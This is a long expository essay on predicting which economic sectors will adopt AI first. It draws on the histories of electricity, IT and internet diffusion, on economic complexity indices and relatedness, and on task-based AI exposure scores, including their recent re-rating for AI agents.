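The gains then came quickly. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour going into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing. The exception was transport equipment, because its growth had already been exceptional in the decade before. That decade included the assembly line at Ford's Highland Park plant, so car makers seem to have made these gains first, with other factories following, helped by Ford's willingness to show visitors how the line worked.

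Productivity growth in the 1920s was much less even outside manufacturing. Over the decade, productivity rose by about 76% in manufacturing, 41% in mining and 14% in farming. Electricity does not fully explain that ranking, or even the surge in manufacturing. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which gave firms a separate reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and higher wages arriving at the same time.

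The dynamo is usually cited to show that general-purpose technologies take decades to adopt. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, attributes the delay to how many things have to change together, including plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and even habits of mind. This explanation is more useful for ranking sectors than the length of the delay. If equipment that still works holds adoption back, sectors that are already expanding or replacing their equipment should reorganise first, and a sector with recent, expensive systems may wait longer than one with none.

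### How well the order of industries held

David's account covers the timing of electrification but does not rank industries. The best source for a ranking is Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), which compares electricity with information technology (IT). It dates the start of each era from the year the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for IT. The spread of electricity levelled off in about 1929, after 35 years. IT was still spreading in 2003, when the paper's data end.

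Electricity appears to have spread more evenly across industries than IT did. Manufacturing industries electrified at much the same time, and the differences between them were widest around 1919. By 1975, six of 62 industries already had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software, while others did not adopt IT substantially until after 1985.

Part of the contrast between electricity's even spread across industries and IT's uneven spread must come from the choice of industries and measures. The electricity figures give its share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing industries, while the IT figures give its share of all capital in industries across the economy. Manufacturing industries resemble one another more than banking resembles farming. Electricity can also supply nearly all of a factory's horsepower, whereas computers will never make up nearly all of a railway's capital.

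Jovanovic and Rousseau also asked whether the industries that used each technology most at the start still did so later. They ranked the industries about every ten years and computed the rank correlation between each pair of years, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the average of their correlations for each number of years between rankings.

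| Years between rankings | Electricity, 15 industries, 1889–1939 | IT, 62 industries, 1961–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the IT correlations as even higher than those for electricity, but on these averages they are slightly lower. Surprisingly, the order of industries changed at nearly the same rate for both technologies, though their eras began more than seventy years apart.

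A correlation of 0.8 means, roughly, that an industry ahead of another today will still be ahead ten years later about four times in five. After forty years the correlation is 0.56, and the industry will still be ahead about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

The earliest rankings are the least reliable. The 1961 ranking of industries by IT had a correlation of 0.65 with the 1971 ranking, compared with 0.91 between 1991 and 2001. In 1961 computers were a tiny part of any industry's capital, so a few large purchases could move an industry several places. Electricity follows the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.71 in the first decade, the lowest of the five. Rankings of sectors by AI use in the first years after ChatGPT have the same weakness as the 1961 IT ranking.

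### From one technology to the next

An industry's lasting lead in adopting one technology doesn't show that it will also lead in adopting the next. The evidence for that is thinner and depends on how closely the two technologies are related.

Most of the industries that adopted electricity quickly had been heavy users of steam. Jovanovic and Rousseau name rubber, primary metals, machinery, and stone, clay and glass. These industries needed a lot of power whatever its source, so a better source was worth more to them. Steam's decline was less orderly, and the correlation between industries' shares of steam power in 1899 and in 1939 was only 0.26.

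The most direct test comes from the internet. *Digital Dispersion* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2002) used a market-research survey of 86,879 American business sites with more than 100 employees, covering the period up to the end of 2000. It separated "participation", such as email and browsing, from "enhancement", which meant using the internet to change how the business ran, for example through electronic commerce.

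By the end of 2000, 88% of the sites had reached the first layer, participation, and only 12.6% the second, enhancement. Participation was close to saturation in most industries, so ranking industries by it would show little. Enhancement varied widely, following long-standing differences in how much industries used computers. The economists attribute this variation to the cost of "co-invention", the work each user has to do to adapt a general technology to its own business. Email needed hardly any of this work, while an online ordering system needed new software, security and usually new procedures.

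A companion study, *Which Industries Use the Internet?* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2003), reports that many of the industries that led in adopting earlier generations of IT also led in adopting the internet. Water transport and warehousing were new among the leaders. Neither had been a notable computer user, but both depend on knowing where goods are, and the internet made that information much easier to share, so they had more to gain from it than from earlier IT.

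The survey covers only one point in time. It excludes government, the armed forces and non-profit organisations, so it provides little information about schools or public hospitals. The economists also warn against generalising from manufacturing, which had the most data at the time, because industries differed so much. That warning also applies to the electricity record, which is almost entirely about factories.

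Industries adopted robots in a quite different order from office computing. The first industrial robot entered use in 1961, and by Goldschlag's figures, 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots sixty years later, compared with 31% of plants making transport equipment. Car makers have to weld and lift large numbers of identical heavy parts. Insurers have no such work, so even long experience with computers would not have made them early adopters of robots.

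Industries that adopt one technology early tend to be early adopters of related technologies, but not of unrelated ones. A forecast for AI therefore depends on which past technology it is compared with. If AI is mainly software, the order in which industries adopted IT is the natural starting point, and the information sector's high use of AI fits that order. For AI in machines, the history of robot adoption is a better guide, and the leading industries could be quite different.

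### Tracing technologies through job adverts

These studies each follow one or two technologies. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) follows 1,286. To find them, the researchers searched about three million American patents for two-word phrases, such as "cloud computing", that occurred in heavily cited patents but not in a large sample of English from before 1970. They used the layout of Wikipedia articles to separate technologies from other phrases, like "greenhouse gases", and kept the technologies that had a burst of patenting after 1976.

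The economists then searched online job adverts from 2010 to 2019 and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. To pick out the important technologies, they counted how often each was mentioned in 321,373 earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors. The 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions account for about 77% of those adverts.

Silicon Valley and the corridor of cities from Boston to Washington contained 56% of the places that did most of the early patenting in these 276 technologies. The jobs then spread out slowly. The unevenness of a technology's job adverts across 917 urban areas fell by 1.85% for each year of its age, which implies about 54 years to complete dispersion. A looser comparison between older and younger technologies gives 82 years. Both figures are extrapolations, because the adverts cover ten years and the economists have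 little data on technologies more than 30 years old.

Early jobs also went disproportionately to graduates. The economists estimate that in the year a technology emerged, about 57% of its job adverts were for college-level work, when only 30% of Americans had a degree. Thirty years later, 50% of the adverts were still for college-level work. Jobs using a technology spread across the country much faster than jobs developing or producing it, which tended to stay near where the technology originated.

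In a short section of the paper, Kalyani and colleagues repeated the exercise for industries, occupations and firms. The unevenness of adverts fell by 1.8% a year across places and 1.6% across firms, but by only 0.7% across occupations and 0.4% across industries, and the figure for industries is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The industries that had done most of the early patenting also had a hiring advantage, and the economists detected no decline in it. *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used only 29 technologies, grouped partly by hand, and also found faster spread across places and firms than across industries and occupations.

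Taken at face value, this means that a technology spreads to a new city or a competing firm far more easily than to a different industry, which strongly supports the idea that sector differences last. Two limits weaken this evidence somewhat. Only 41% of the adverts had an industry code, and the adverts mix the makers of a technology with its users, so a software company hiring people to build a product counts along with a hotel hiring people to use it. Because the work of making a technology stays in the same industry, the figures may overstate how slowly its use spreads between industries.

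Kalyani and colleagues also point out that employers stop mentioning a technology in job adverts once everybody uses it, an effect the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". An industry that uses a technology routinely could therefore look as if it had never adopted it. The study measures where employers still name a technology in adverts, which is probably closer to absorption than to first use, but does not exactly match either.

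### What carries over to AI

The internet's two layers of adoption, participation and enhancement, look like the best template for general-purpose AI. Chat assistants resemble participation. They cost little, need almost no adaptation, and can reach most sectors within a few years, so sectors should differ less in whether they use them at all. Absorption resembles enhancement and should follow older differences between sectors in computing, because a firm whose records and procedures are already in software has less co-invention to do. For example, an AI system can read a bank's transactions today, while a building contractor may first have to digitize its paper site records.

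Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) compare the internet with AI in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. They argue that which sectors adopt a technology depends on its particular benefits as well as on co-invention costs. Warehousing moved up the adoption ranking because the internet solved a problem that warehouses had. AI that handles text and speech could do the same for a sector that computers had never helped much, so a forecast that copies the IT ranking will miss some of the sectors that move up.

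Firm size should also affect how early sectors adopt AI, as it did with past technologies. Forman and colleagues restricted their survey to sites with more than 100 employees partly because very small sites rarely made the more advanced investments. Much of a firm's co-invention cost is the same however many people use the result, so a large firm can spread it over more users. Sectors made up of small businesses, such as construction or restaurants, are at a disadvantage that cheaper AI models won't remove, although a supplier that sells them a finished product could.

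The record on skills also suggests that sectors with many graduates will lead early, but it is less clear for how long. Kalyani and colleagues examined why technologies gradually reach less-educated workers. The shift from developing a technology to using it explained about a fifth of the change, and requirements for training or experience explained none. They interpret this as a sign that standardisation is part of the explanation. A chat assistant takes instructions in ordinary language from the first day, so it may reach less-educated workers sooner than the typical technology in their sample did. Software that a firm has to configure and supervise is more like the older technologies.

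The physical rebuilding that slowed the dynamo's adoption is the part of its history that applies least to AI. Firms can use an AI model through the internet without a new building, and the capital cost in Mansfield's analysis is close to zero for a subscription. The speed of adoption should then depend mostly on profitability and on the cost of reorganising, which neither Mansfield nor Jovanovic and Rousseau measured. David's point about old equipment that still works may apply, however. Replacing an insurer's twenty-year-old claims system costs money and risks disruption, so the insurer may add AI to the old process, much as textile mills attached motors to their existing shafts. A sector could therefore lead in computing and still be slow to reorganise around AI, and the IT ranking cannot show which sectors those are.

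## Economic complexity as a predictor of AI adoption

Economic complexity is meant to measure the know-how in an economy today, whereas forecasts based on electricity and computing rank industries by how they took up earlier technologies. Making a jet engine takes engineers, specialised suppliers, testing laboratories and managers who can coordinate them, and AI might also be easier to put to work in an economy with those abilities. Researchers have used complexity to predict how ready whole countries are for AI, but nobody appears to have used it to predict which sectors will adopt AI first. The standard scores also leave out most of those sectors.

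### From exports to a complexity score

Economists can't observe know-how directly, so they infer it from what countries sell abroad. César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann introduced the two standard scores in 2009, the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) for countries and the Product Complexity Index (PCI) for products. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, an overview from Harvard's Growth Lab, explain the calculation. It begins with "revealed comparative advantage" (RCA), which compares a product's share of one country's exports with its share of world exports:

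$$\mathrm{RCA}_{cp} = \frac{x_{cp}/E_c}{W_p/W}$$

Here $x_{cp}$ is the value of country $c$'s exports of product $p$, $E_c$ is the value of all the country's exports, $W_p$ is the value of world exports of the product, and $W$ is the value of all world exports. If coffee makes up 5% of a country's exports and 0.2% of world exports, the RCA is 25. A product counts as a competitive export if its RCA is above 1, and the rest of the calculation uses only whether it meets this threshold. A country's diversity is the number of products it exports competitively, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it competitively.

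Neither count measures know-how well by itself. A product can be rare because few countries know how to make it or because few have the ore. The indices separate these cases by repeated averaging. In each round, each product's score becomes the average score of its exporters, and each country's score then becomes the average score of its products.

Suppose that country A exports products 1, 2 and 3, country B exports products 1 and 2, and country C exports only product 1. Their diversities, the number of products each exports, are 3, 2 and 1. In the first round, each product's score is the average diversity of the countries that export it, which gives 2 for product 1, 2.5 for product 2 and 3 for product 3. In the second round, each country's score is the average score of the products it exports, which gives $(2 + 2.5 + 3)/3 = 2.5$ for A, $(2 + 2.5)/2 = 2.25$ for B and 2 for C.

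Now suppose C also exports an ore that nobody else sells, so it has the same diversity as B. The ore is as rare as product 3, but it scores only 2 because its one exporter sells just two products, while product 3 still scores 3. After the second round, C scores 2.17 and B scores 2.42.

With more rounds the scores bunch together. In the original example, the gap between A and C shrinks from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.125, so economists standardise the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A then scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1, however many pairs of rounds one runs. In practice a computer skips the rounds and calculates their limit from a matrix of similarities between countries:

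$$\widetilde{M}_{cc'} = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_p \frac{M_{cp}M_{c'p}}{k_p}$$

$M_{cp}$ is 1 if country $c$ exports product $p$ competitively and 0 if not, $k_c$ is the country's diversity, and $k_p$ is the product's ubiquity. An entry is large when two countries export the same rare products. The ECI is the eigenvector that belongs to the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. (The one for the largest eigenvalue gives every country the same number.)

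In the Growth Lab's ranking for 2024, Japan comes first of 146 countries with an economic complexity index (ECI) of 1.69, followed by Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. Chad is last at −3.52. Among 1,229 products ranked by product complexity index (PCI), photographic plates and film come first, and machinery for making semiconductors and electronics comes second at 1.96. Crude oil (−3.61) and cocoa beans (−4.84) are near the bottom. A high PCI means that the few countries selling a product also sell other things that few countries sell. The product need not be new or growing, as photographic film shows.

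### What the score measures

*Interpreting Economic Complexity* (Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym, 2017) shows that calculating the ECI is equivalent to a standard method for sorting the nodes of a network into two groups by similarity. The calculation places countries along a line so that those with similar exports sit close together. A country's ECI is the average PCI of its competitive exports, so it reflects the kinds of products the country sells rather than the number. Economists often describe the ECI as a measure of how many abilities a country has, which goes further than the mathematics. Across British local authorities, an ECI based on employment is higher where pay is higher but lower where industries are more diverse.

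The main rival, the Fitness-Complexity method, does reward diversity. As *From innovation to diversification* (2015) sets it out, a country's fitness $F$ is the sum, and not the average, of the scores $Q$ of its products:

$$F_c = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p \qquad\qquad Q_p = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}/F_c}$$

Every score starts at 1, and the scores are divided by their mean after each round. The second formula gives the least fit exporters the most weight. If a country with very low fitness can export a product competitively, $1/F_c$ is large and the product's score falls, even if Japan exports it too. The reasoning is that a product cannot be very hard to make if a country with few abilities makes it. In the three-country example, two rounds give A a fitness of 1.83, B 0.83 and C 0.33. The order is the same as before, but A is much further ahead because fitness counts every product it exports. A country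 that sells a few sophisticated products and little else does well on the ECI and less well on fitness.

Researchers have compared these methods mainly by how well they predict economic growth. *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (2017) compared both with a revised index, ECI+, on data from 1973 to 2013, and found that ECI+ predicted growth best in most of its tests. The method that best predicts growth may not best predict AI adoption, so these results give forecasters little reason to prefer one method.

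### Relatedness and the product space

Complexity scores rank countries and products, while relatedness estimates how big a step it would be for a country to start making something new. Hidalgo and three colleagues formalised relatedness in 2007. Two products are close if the same countries tend to export both. Their proximity is the number of countries that export both competitively, divided by the ubiquity of the more common one. In the three-country example, A and B both export products 1 and 2, and three countries export product 1, so the proximity is 2/3. The proximity of products 2 and 3 is 1/2, and that of products 1 and 3 is 1/3.

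A country's relatedness to a product it doesn't yet export is the share of that product's total proximity to other products that comes from products the country already exports. Country C exports only product 1. Its relatedness to product 2 is $\frac{2/3}{2/3 + 1/2} = 0.57$, and its relatedness to product 3 is $\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/2} = 0.40$, so C should find it easier to move into product 2 than into product 3.

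Connecting all the close pairs gives a network called the product space, with machinery and chemicals in a dense core and raw materials at the sparse edge. Countries usually diversify into products near those they already make, so Chacua and Hartog doubt that economies can easily leap into advanced industries. By analogy, a sector would adopt the AI uses closest to what it already does. A bank, for example, might go from automated fraud checks to AI review of transactions. This forecast is plausible, but the product space records what countries make, and a firm can use a technology it could not make.

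### Complexity and national readiness for AI

*Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank paper, is the most direct test so far. Its outcome variable is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, which rates 174 countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, workforce skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. To measure complexity, Mandon combined an Economic Complexity Index based on exports with one based on research papers, keeping the component that explained more than half of their joint variation. This is a weak criterion because the main component of two variables always explains at least half.

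Across 125 countries, complexity explained 79% of the variation in preparedness, or 70% after weighting countries by population. It explained 70% among the 43 poorest countries but only 45% among the 69 middle-income countries. Mandon suggests that middle-income governments have enough money to choose ambitious digital policies, while the poorest have little room to depart from what their economies allow.

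He then looked for countries that scored above both their predicted score and the typical score for their income group. Ten rich countries qualified, including South Korea, Denmark, Australia and Singapore, which had the highest preparedness of all. The United States and Switzerland did not qualify, because their high scores were about what their complexity predicted. China, Malaysia and Kazakhstan qualified in the upper-middle group, and India, Vietnam and Rwanda in the lower groups. Brazil, Mexico and Turkey scored lower than predicted.

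Kazakhstan mostly exports hydrocarbons and minerals, and it ranks 76th of 133 countries on export complexity and 121st of 130 on research complexity. Yet its AI preparedness is well above what its complexity would predict. A country can export simple goods and still run its banks and government offices on modern software. Complexity scores based on exports don't measure this, and a ranking of sectors would have the same problem.

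Mandon's correlation also partly reflects overlap between his measures, because the preparedness index includes research spending and scientific education, and one of his two complexity measures is based on published research. The index measures conditions that a government or an economist would expect to help adoption, such as internet access and adaptable laws, but not whether anybody uses AI.

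### Does complexity add anything to income?

Rich countries tend to have complex exports, so complexity may predict AI readiness only because it tracks income. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the preparedness index and the logarithm of GDP per capita, while Mandon reports 0.89 between the index and complexity. The samples differ, but on these figures complexity predicts the index no better than GDP per capita does. Mandon sorted countries by income group but did not include income and complexity in the same regression.

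The Economic Complexity Index (ECI) contains information about future economic growth that income lacks. In the early 2000s, China, Vietnam and Poland all had exports more complex than their incomes would suggest, and all three then grew for years. *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) tests this relationship on growth in 1999–2009 and 2009–2019. A country's initial income explained 9% of the variation in growth over a decade. Adding the ECI raised this to 19%, and allowing the effect of complexity to vary with income raised it to 23%, with complexity mattering less in richer countries. These results concern growth, not AI adoption, and they leave most of the variation unexplained.

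AI companies now publish how much people in each country use their products, which is a better outcome to predict than a readiness score. Anthropic (2026) finds that GDP per capita explains much of the difference between countries in the use of its assistant, Claude, with 1% more income going with about 0.7% more use per person. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* reworks the same data and finds that the relationship fails among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Complexity might explain what income misses there, but Mandon's fit was also weakest among middle-income countries, so both might fail for the same reason.

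A country's job mix is a stronger rival to economic complexity as a predictor of AI adoption than income is. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gave 141 countries an AI exposure score, the share of work that AI could speed up, averaged over each country's occupations. The scores predicted national use of Claude and ChatGPT, and also Microsoft's estimates of AI adoption. Countries scoring 0.10 higher had about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person. The share of white-collar workers accounted for 91% of the variation in exposure, and income for 77%. The first figure is unsurprising because the score is built from occupations, but it explains why Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, ranks first and Burundi, with its subsistence farmers, last.

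But development also explains much of that link. After controlling for income, internet access and region, the *Global Automation Atlas* finds that its own exposure measures are slightly negatively correlated with Claude use per person (−0.12 and −0.16), but still positively correlated with the share of use that is for work (0.47 and 0.50). National ECI scores and usage figures are both public, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for complexity, which would regress one on the other while controlling for income and job mix.

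### AI investment, hardware and patents in the product space

Several studies place AI in the product space, but they cover where countries develop or sell AI-related products. *AI specialization for pathways of economic diversification* (Mishra, Koopman and colleagues, 2023) uses data on private investment in AI companies across 80 countries and 29 sub-sectors, such as computer vision, and on exports of 35 kinds of goods and 12 kinds of services. It calculates an RCA for investment in the same way as for exports. It then looks for cases where countries that specialised in a branch of AI tended to specialise in a particular export some years later, and keeps the links that were stronger than chance would produce.

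Mishra, Zaccaria and Osorio Rodarte report in *Artificial intelligence (AI) can help developing economies diversify*, a summary for general readers, that robot automation is strongly linked to machinery, metal products and chemicals, and image recognition to food processing, where it can sort good produce from bad. They suggest that Mexico could strengthen its metal industry by investing in robot automation, and that AI for agriculture could raise Indian farmers' productivity.

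These links might help in guessing which type of AI suits which sector, but not when or in what order sectors will adopt it. They relate AI investment to later exports, whereas a forecast of adoption needs to predict a sector's use of AI from its existing know-how. The investment data also record where AI companies raised money, not where their customers are. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that, because RCA is a ratio, a country that puts a small sum into one branch of AI and nothing into the others looks highly specialised in it. Sub-Saharan Africa received 0.2% of the world's AI investment in 2019–2020, so for many countries the pattern is based on very little investment.

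Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, did something similar for 103 goods that the World Trade Organization lists as enabling AI, such as memory chips. Japan leads their index. It specialises in 64 of the goods and China in 66, but Japan ranks higher because its goods are more complex on average. Complexity otherwise adds almost nothing to the measure, since a country's score before standardisation has a correlation of 0.997 with a plain count of the goods it specialises in.

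Moon and colleagues also checked whether relatedness predicted change. Countries whose exports in 2007–2011 were close to the AI goods they did not yet specialise in saw those goods' share of exports rise more by 2019–2023. They did not clearly specialise in more of the goods or rise in the index. Moon and colleagues state that their measures omit software, services, access to computing power and adoption.

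Patents are one indicator of who invents AI. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, studied AI patents from 1974 to 2018 and found that AI's core technologies had become more complex and less related to one another. If so, inventing AI now takes more specialised know-how than it once did, which may be one reason so few countries do it. Sector forecasts concern the use of AI, which takes far less know-how through a website.

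### Two opposite predictions

Even with a perfect measure of complexity, it would be unclear whether complex sectors should adopt AI earlier or later. One argument is that they will adopt it early because they employ people who can judge whether a model's output is right, rewrite a procedure around the model and connect it to existing systems. Economists call this know-how absorptive capacity. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Imam and Temple (2026) recommend that governments invest not only in access to AI but also in absorptive capacity, especially where human capital is low.

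The opposite argument is that complex work is harder to hand over to AI because its parts depend on one another, much of the knowledge is unwritten, and mistakes are hard to spot. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers rated their willingness to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 3.2 for simple tasks and roughly half a point lower for complex ones. Managers who often used AI themselves, or whose firms already used more AI applications, were more willing, though this may be because managers who are keen on AI adopt more of it in the first place.

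These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because the know-how argument is mostly about whether a sector uses AI, and the difficulty argument is about how much work it hands over completely. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that countries with high use of Claude were less likely to delegate whole tasks to it than countries with low use, even after adjusting for the kinds of task. People in the high-use countries more often worked through a problem with the model. If sectors behave the same way, a law firm might use AI every day long before it lets an agent complete a contract, while a simpler business might start later but automate more of its work.

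"Complexity" also means something different in each argument. The managers considered individual tasks, while the PCI rates a whole product. A maker of semiconductor machinery has plenty of simple tasks, such as matching invoices. A cocoa farm's product is simple, but software can do few of the farm's tasks. Many products with a low PCI come from farms and mines, where the work is physical, so a low score does not mean that the work is easy to automate.

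To separate the arguments, researchers could compare sectors where AI could do a similar share of the work and see whether the more complex ones adopt earlier. The answer may also change over time. Imam and Temple ask whether AI will mainly help skilled workers and capable firms or make new technology cheaper to adopt for everyone else. If AI agents can install software and teach people to use it, a sector would need less know-how to get started, and complexity would become a weaker predictor of which sectors adopt first.

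### Software and services

The PCI is hard to use for a sector forecast mainly because it covers exported goods, while the heaviest users of AI in surveys are service industries such as information, finance and professional services. The 1,229 products in the Growth Lab's ranking do not include bank loans, legal opinions or hospital stays. One could average product scores to rank branches of manufacturing, farming and mining, but that ranking would leave out the sectors where most AI use now takes place.

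Adding services to the trade data helps only a little because the service categories are broad. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016), which attempted this, notes that earlier work had combined highly detailed goods data with aggregated services data. Trade statistics can put basic IT outsourcing and advanced software development under the same heading, "computer and information services", and they miss software that people download or use online.

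Juhász, Wachs and colleagues (2024), in *The Software Complexity of Nations*, got around this with data from GitHub. They counted the people in each of 163 countries who uploaded code in each of 150 programming languages, grouped the languages into 59 bundles that programmers tend to use together, and calculated the ECI from these bundles instead of products. On a scale from −1 to 1, Russia scores 0.11 for exports and 0.87 for software. Indonesia and Pakistan also score much higher on software than on the other measures. Across 93 countries, export complexity, population and natural resources explained 69% of the variation in GDP per capita, and adding software complexity raised this to 75%. Countries were also more likely to move into software bundles related to those they already specialised in.

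For AI, a national complexity score based on GitHub code is probably a better measure of know-how than exports are, since people who write software are well placed to connect AI to other systems. But the score misses code that people don't upload to GitHub, and it can't show which sectors have the skills, because a programmer at a bank and one at a games studio count the same way.

Employment data come closer to a ranking of sectors. Mealy and colleagues applied the same formulas to jobs, replacing countries with regions and products with industries or occupations. The table shows some of their highest and lowest scores next to those from the Growth Lab's export data.

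| Data | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| World exports, 2024 | Photographic film, semiconductor machinery | Crude oil, tin ore, cocoa beans |
| Industries across UK local authorities, 2011 | Reinsurance, fund management, legal services, accounting, advertising | Hard coal mining, weaving, cement, basic iron and steel |
| Occupations across US states, 2010 | Lawyers, journalists, software developers, financial analysts | Truck drivers, welders, machine setters |

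The rows for jobs closely resemble a list of heavy and light users of AI, although the data are more than a decade older than ChatGPT. But the formulas find industries that cluster in the same places, which in Britain are mostly in inner London, and the City of London and Tower Hamlets rank highest among local authorities. Reinsurance may score highly because it is concentrated in the same few streets as other well-paid office work, the kind of work language models do best. In that case the ranking would match AI use, but know-how would not be the reason. The geography also produces some odd rankings. Making magnetic and optical media is among the top ten British industries. In the American data, the group of production workers that includes semiconductor processors is in the bottom ten, although the machinery for making semiconductors ranks near the top for exports.

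Local services such as hospitals and schools are also a problem, because every region needs them and so they look ubiquitous however much skill they demand. *The Economic Complexity of US Metropolitan Areas* (Fritz and Manduca, 2019) included such industries in its scores and found that they were less complex on average than industries that sell to other regions, with some exceptions. A forecast based on these scores would tend to rank health care and education low for reasons unrelated to their ability to use AI.

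*Digitalisation in European regions* (Apostol and Hernández-Rodríguez, 2025) used relatedness and complexity to study how regions' existing digital capabilities shaped their adoption of new web technologies. For comparing sectors rather than regions, the measure in *A job-based assessment of economic complexity* (Russo, Scaramozzino and Zaccaria, 2025) would be more suitable. It estimates an industry's capabilities from the quality and diversity of the skills in its occupations, so it depends less on where the industry is located. Comparing those scores with the share of firms using AI in each industry, among industries with similar exposure to AI, would directly test whether know-how predicts adoption by sector.

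## Task exposure and sector readiness indices

Most forecasts of where AI will spread start from the tasks in each job. Researchers judge which tasks AI could do or speed up, then average the results into an AI exposure score, first for the job and then for the sector. Every sector has jobs, so these scores cover banks and hospitals as well as factories, unlike complexity measures based on exports. Readiness indices add factors that might help or hinder adoption, such as a sector's data, staff and regulators. Both describe what could happen, so they are useful as forecasts only if high-scoring sectors adopt earlier, which few researchers have checked.

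### From tasks to a sector score

The best-known exposure scores date from 2023. Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three co-authors had people and the language model GPT-4 rate each task in O\*NET, a US government database of what workers do in each occupation. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality. It scored 1 if a language model could do this alone, 0.5 if the model would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

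Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, turn such ratings into a job score by weighting each task by the time it takes:

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the exposure of job $k$, $\beta_{k,i}$ is the rating of task $i$, and $\pi_{k,i}$ is the share of the job's time spent on that task.

In an invented example from legal services, a paralegal spends half the week searching and summarising documents, which AI can speed up on its own (a score of 1). Another 30% goes on updating case records, which would take software linked to the firm's database (0.5), and 20% on meeting clients and witnesses (0). The paralegal's score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65$. Lawyers score 0.60 and other staff, such as receptionists, score 0.30. If half the sector's workers are lawyers, 30% are paralegals and 20% are other staff,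 the sector scores $0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.30$, or about 0.56.

Falck and Roehe's *From potential to practice* calculates exposure by sector for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, matching the 2023 scores to a European survey of who works in which job and industry. Information and communication had the highest exposure in all four countries, and finance and professional services also scored high. Manufacturing, mining, hotels and restaurants, and construction scored much lower, and farming came last. The order hardly differed between countries, partly because each job gets the same American score everywhere, so only the mix of jobs can vary.

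Averaging also hides how tasks fit together. Murugan and colleagues note that two jobs with the same average exposure can respond to AI quite differently if one is a chain of steps, because a single slow step then delays the rest. *Workers exposure to AI*, a research brief, points out that the scores measure what AI could technically automate, not whether doing so would be profitable.

### Re-rating jobs for AI agents

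The 2023 ratings assume a chat model that cannot browse the web or operate other software by itself. AI agents can now do both, so the ratings are out of date, although economists were still using them in 2026. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that researchers should treat every exposure score as a measurement from a particular date and repeat it regularly.

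Mouchel and colleagues re-rated all 18,796 combinations of job and task in the database. They asked what a 2026 agent could do, assuming it could plan, browse the public web and work in ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but had no special connection to the company's internal systems. Seven openly available language models did the rating. Each received recent news and research on the task and some facts about working conditions, and had to split the task into parts and rate the whole task by the part that takes the most time.

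Court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, because much of their work happens live or in person. Market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Average exposure across 923 occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.245, even though AI was improving quickly. This is mainly because GPT-4 had put 41% of tasks in the class that needs extra software or image understanding, while the new raters put only 12 to 24% there. Six of the seven new raters put more tasks than GPT-4 did in the class that AI could speed up alone.

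These figures come from the version of the index that weights the seven raters to match recorded use of Claude. Claude use was measurable for only 7.6% of tasks, so the fitting procedure gave the strictest rater half the weight. With equal weights, average exposure is 0.297.

The number of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on a judgement about how much weight to give tasks that need extra software. On the 2023 scores, 5.5 million American workers are in jobs scoring above 0.5 if such tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count half, and 74.1 million if they count in full. The re-rated index fitted to Claude use gives 8.6, 30.1 and 45.0 million for the same three weightings. In a forecast by sector, the weight is a guess about timing, because a sector whose exposure depends on software nobody has built yet will probably adopt later than one with the same average score that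 can use a general-purpose agent today.

The re-rated index may still understate what agents can do. The raters are mid-sized models, small enough to run on a single chip, and they are judging a system more capable than themselves. The test of whether AI halves the time a task takes also suits a worker who uses AI on one task after another, but it misses the gain from handing over a day's work as one job.

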